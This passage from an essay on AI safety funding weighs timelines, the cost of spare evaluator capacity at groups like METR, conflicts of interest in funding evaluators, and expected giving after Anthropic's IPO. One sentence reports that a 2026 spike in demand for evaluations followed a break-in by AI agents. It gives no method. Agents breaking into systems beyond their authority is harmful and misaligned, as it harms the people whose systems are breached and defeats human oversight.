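Longer timelines favor training students, founding research fields and sending people into government careers. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also expects the world to change a lot during a longer wait, including which companies lead in AI. The ability to design a fair test should still be useful in 2035, but close ties to one company may not be.

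Hardly anyone is certain enough to plan for only one of these cases. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord, reports that in July he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

Slow projects can be worth starting even on the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for expecting AI to advance quickly. Ord reads that forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. A program that produces results only in January 2033 would therefore have a 37% chance of being ready in time. It would be a better choice than a project with immediate results if it did at least 2.7 times as much good when ready in time. These figures date from March, and AI research has sped up since, so people who now expect an earlier date should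 require a larger benefit from slow projects.

A demand spike can come long before transformative AI. The 2026 spike followed a break-in by AI agents, and even someone who expects AGI in 2045 should expect more incidents before then.

### Paying for people to be ready

Spare capacity looks wasteful in years without a spike. Three extra investigators at METR's top advertised salary would cost about $1.5 million a year, or $7.5 million per spike if one came every five years.

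A reserve would be much cheaper. Ten people employed elsewhere could train together for two weeks a year for about $190,000 at the same salary. But the next crisis may keep all their employers busy at once. METR borrowed Greenblatt from Redwood in August, but might not have been able to borrow ten people.

Between crises, full-time investigators could repeat old tests, look for errors planted by colleagues, or study smaller incidents. This work keeps their skills fresh, and they can drop it the same day if something serious happens. This only works if managers don't promise clients all of the investigators' time.

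Funding for this is harder to find, because a client who wants one assessment has little reason to pay for the years in between. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, had to raise money for a similar purpose. Its recipients need mobile phones, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the charity secured investments this year to build up its phone supply before an expected rise in donations, though its president admitted he didn't know what would happen.

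AI evaluators have extra difficulty finding funding because many of the people rich enough to support them own shares in the companies being evaluated. METR turns down donations from those companies' employees. Foundations can also have ties to the industry. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic, though they moved their stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. Government money avoids this conflict, but it can bring political pressure.

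### The money expected from Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion at the share price of November 23. These are all held in shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes their total value by about $16 billion. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

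A commenter on Asya's essay argued that when money is plentiful, people and projects worth funding are scarce, and capacity-building produces them. Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, drew a related conclusion for other donors in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), where he expected their money to do much more good if given before Anthropic's employees become rich than after.

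The size of the effect depends on how fast donors give and where the money goes. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier booms the wealthy gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year, compared with the roughly 10% that one widely read forecast assumes for AI donors. Suppose 5% of the giving goes to AI safety and most of the rest to causes such as global health. If donors gave away 10% of the $144 billion each year, AI safety would get $720 million a year, or about $650,000 for every person in the 2025 count of the field. At 1.25%, it would get $90 million, less than Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

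AI safety is short of grantmakers and senior staff, so it could easily spend an extra $50 billion on projects with nobody good enough to lead them. *the third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* argues that even this much money won't be hard to spend, since American philanthropy grew by $30 billion last year, but that figure covers every kind of charity.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard reports, and the founders may have to wait until November. Six months is long enough to hire grantmakers and plan projects, but not to train senior researchers to lead them. Some of the money may take much longer to reach projects, because donors can leave shares in donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement.

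Organizations also have to plan for receiving less money than they hoped, which happened to many when FTX collapsed. Kaufman told Transformer (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*) that, unlike FTX's grants, gifts of legitimately earned shares would not be clawed back. But a fall in the share price would shrink future gifts, so an organization that hires based on a pledge could have to lay people off a year later.

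Anthropic's employees are well placed to fund training programs and alignment research, where independence from the company matters less. Donors with no stake in an AI company could then concentrate on funding evaluators, who can't take the employees' money without risking their independence.
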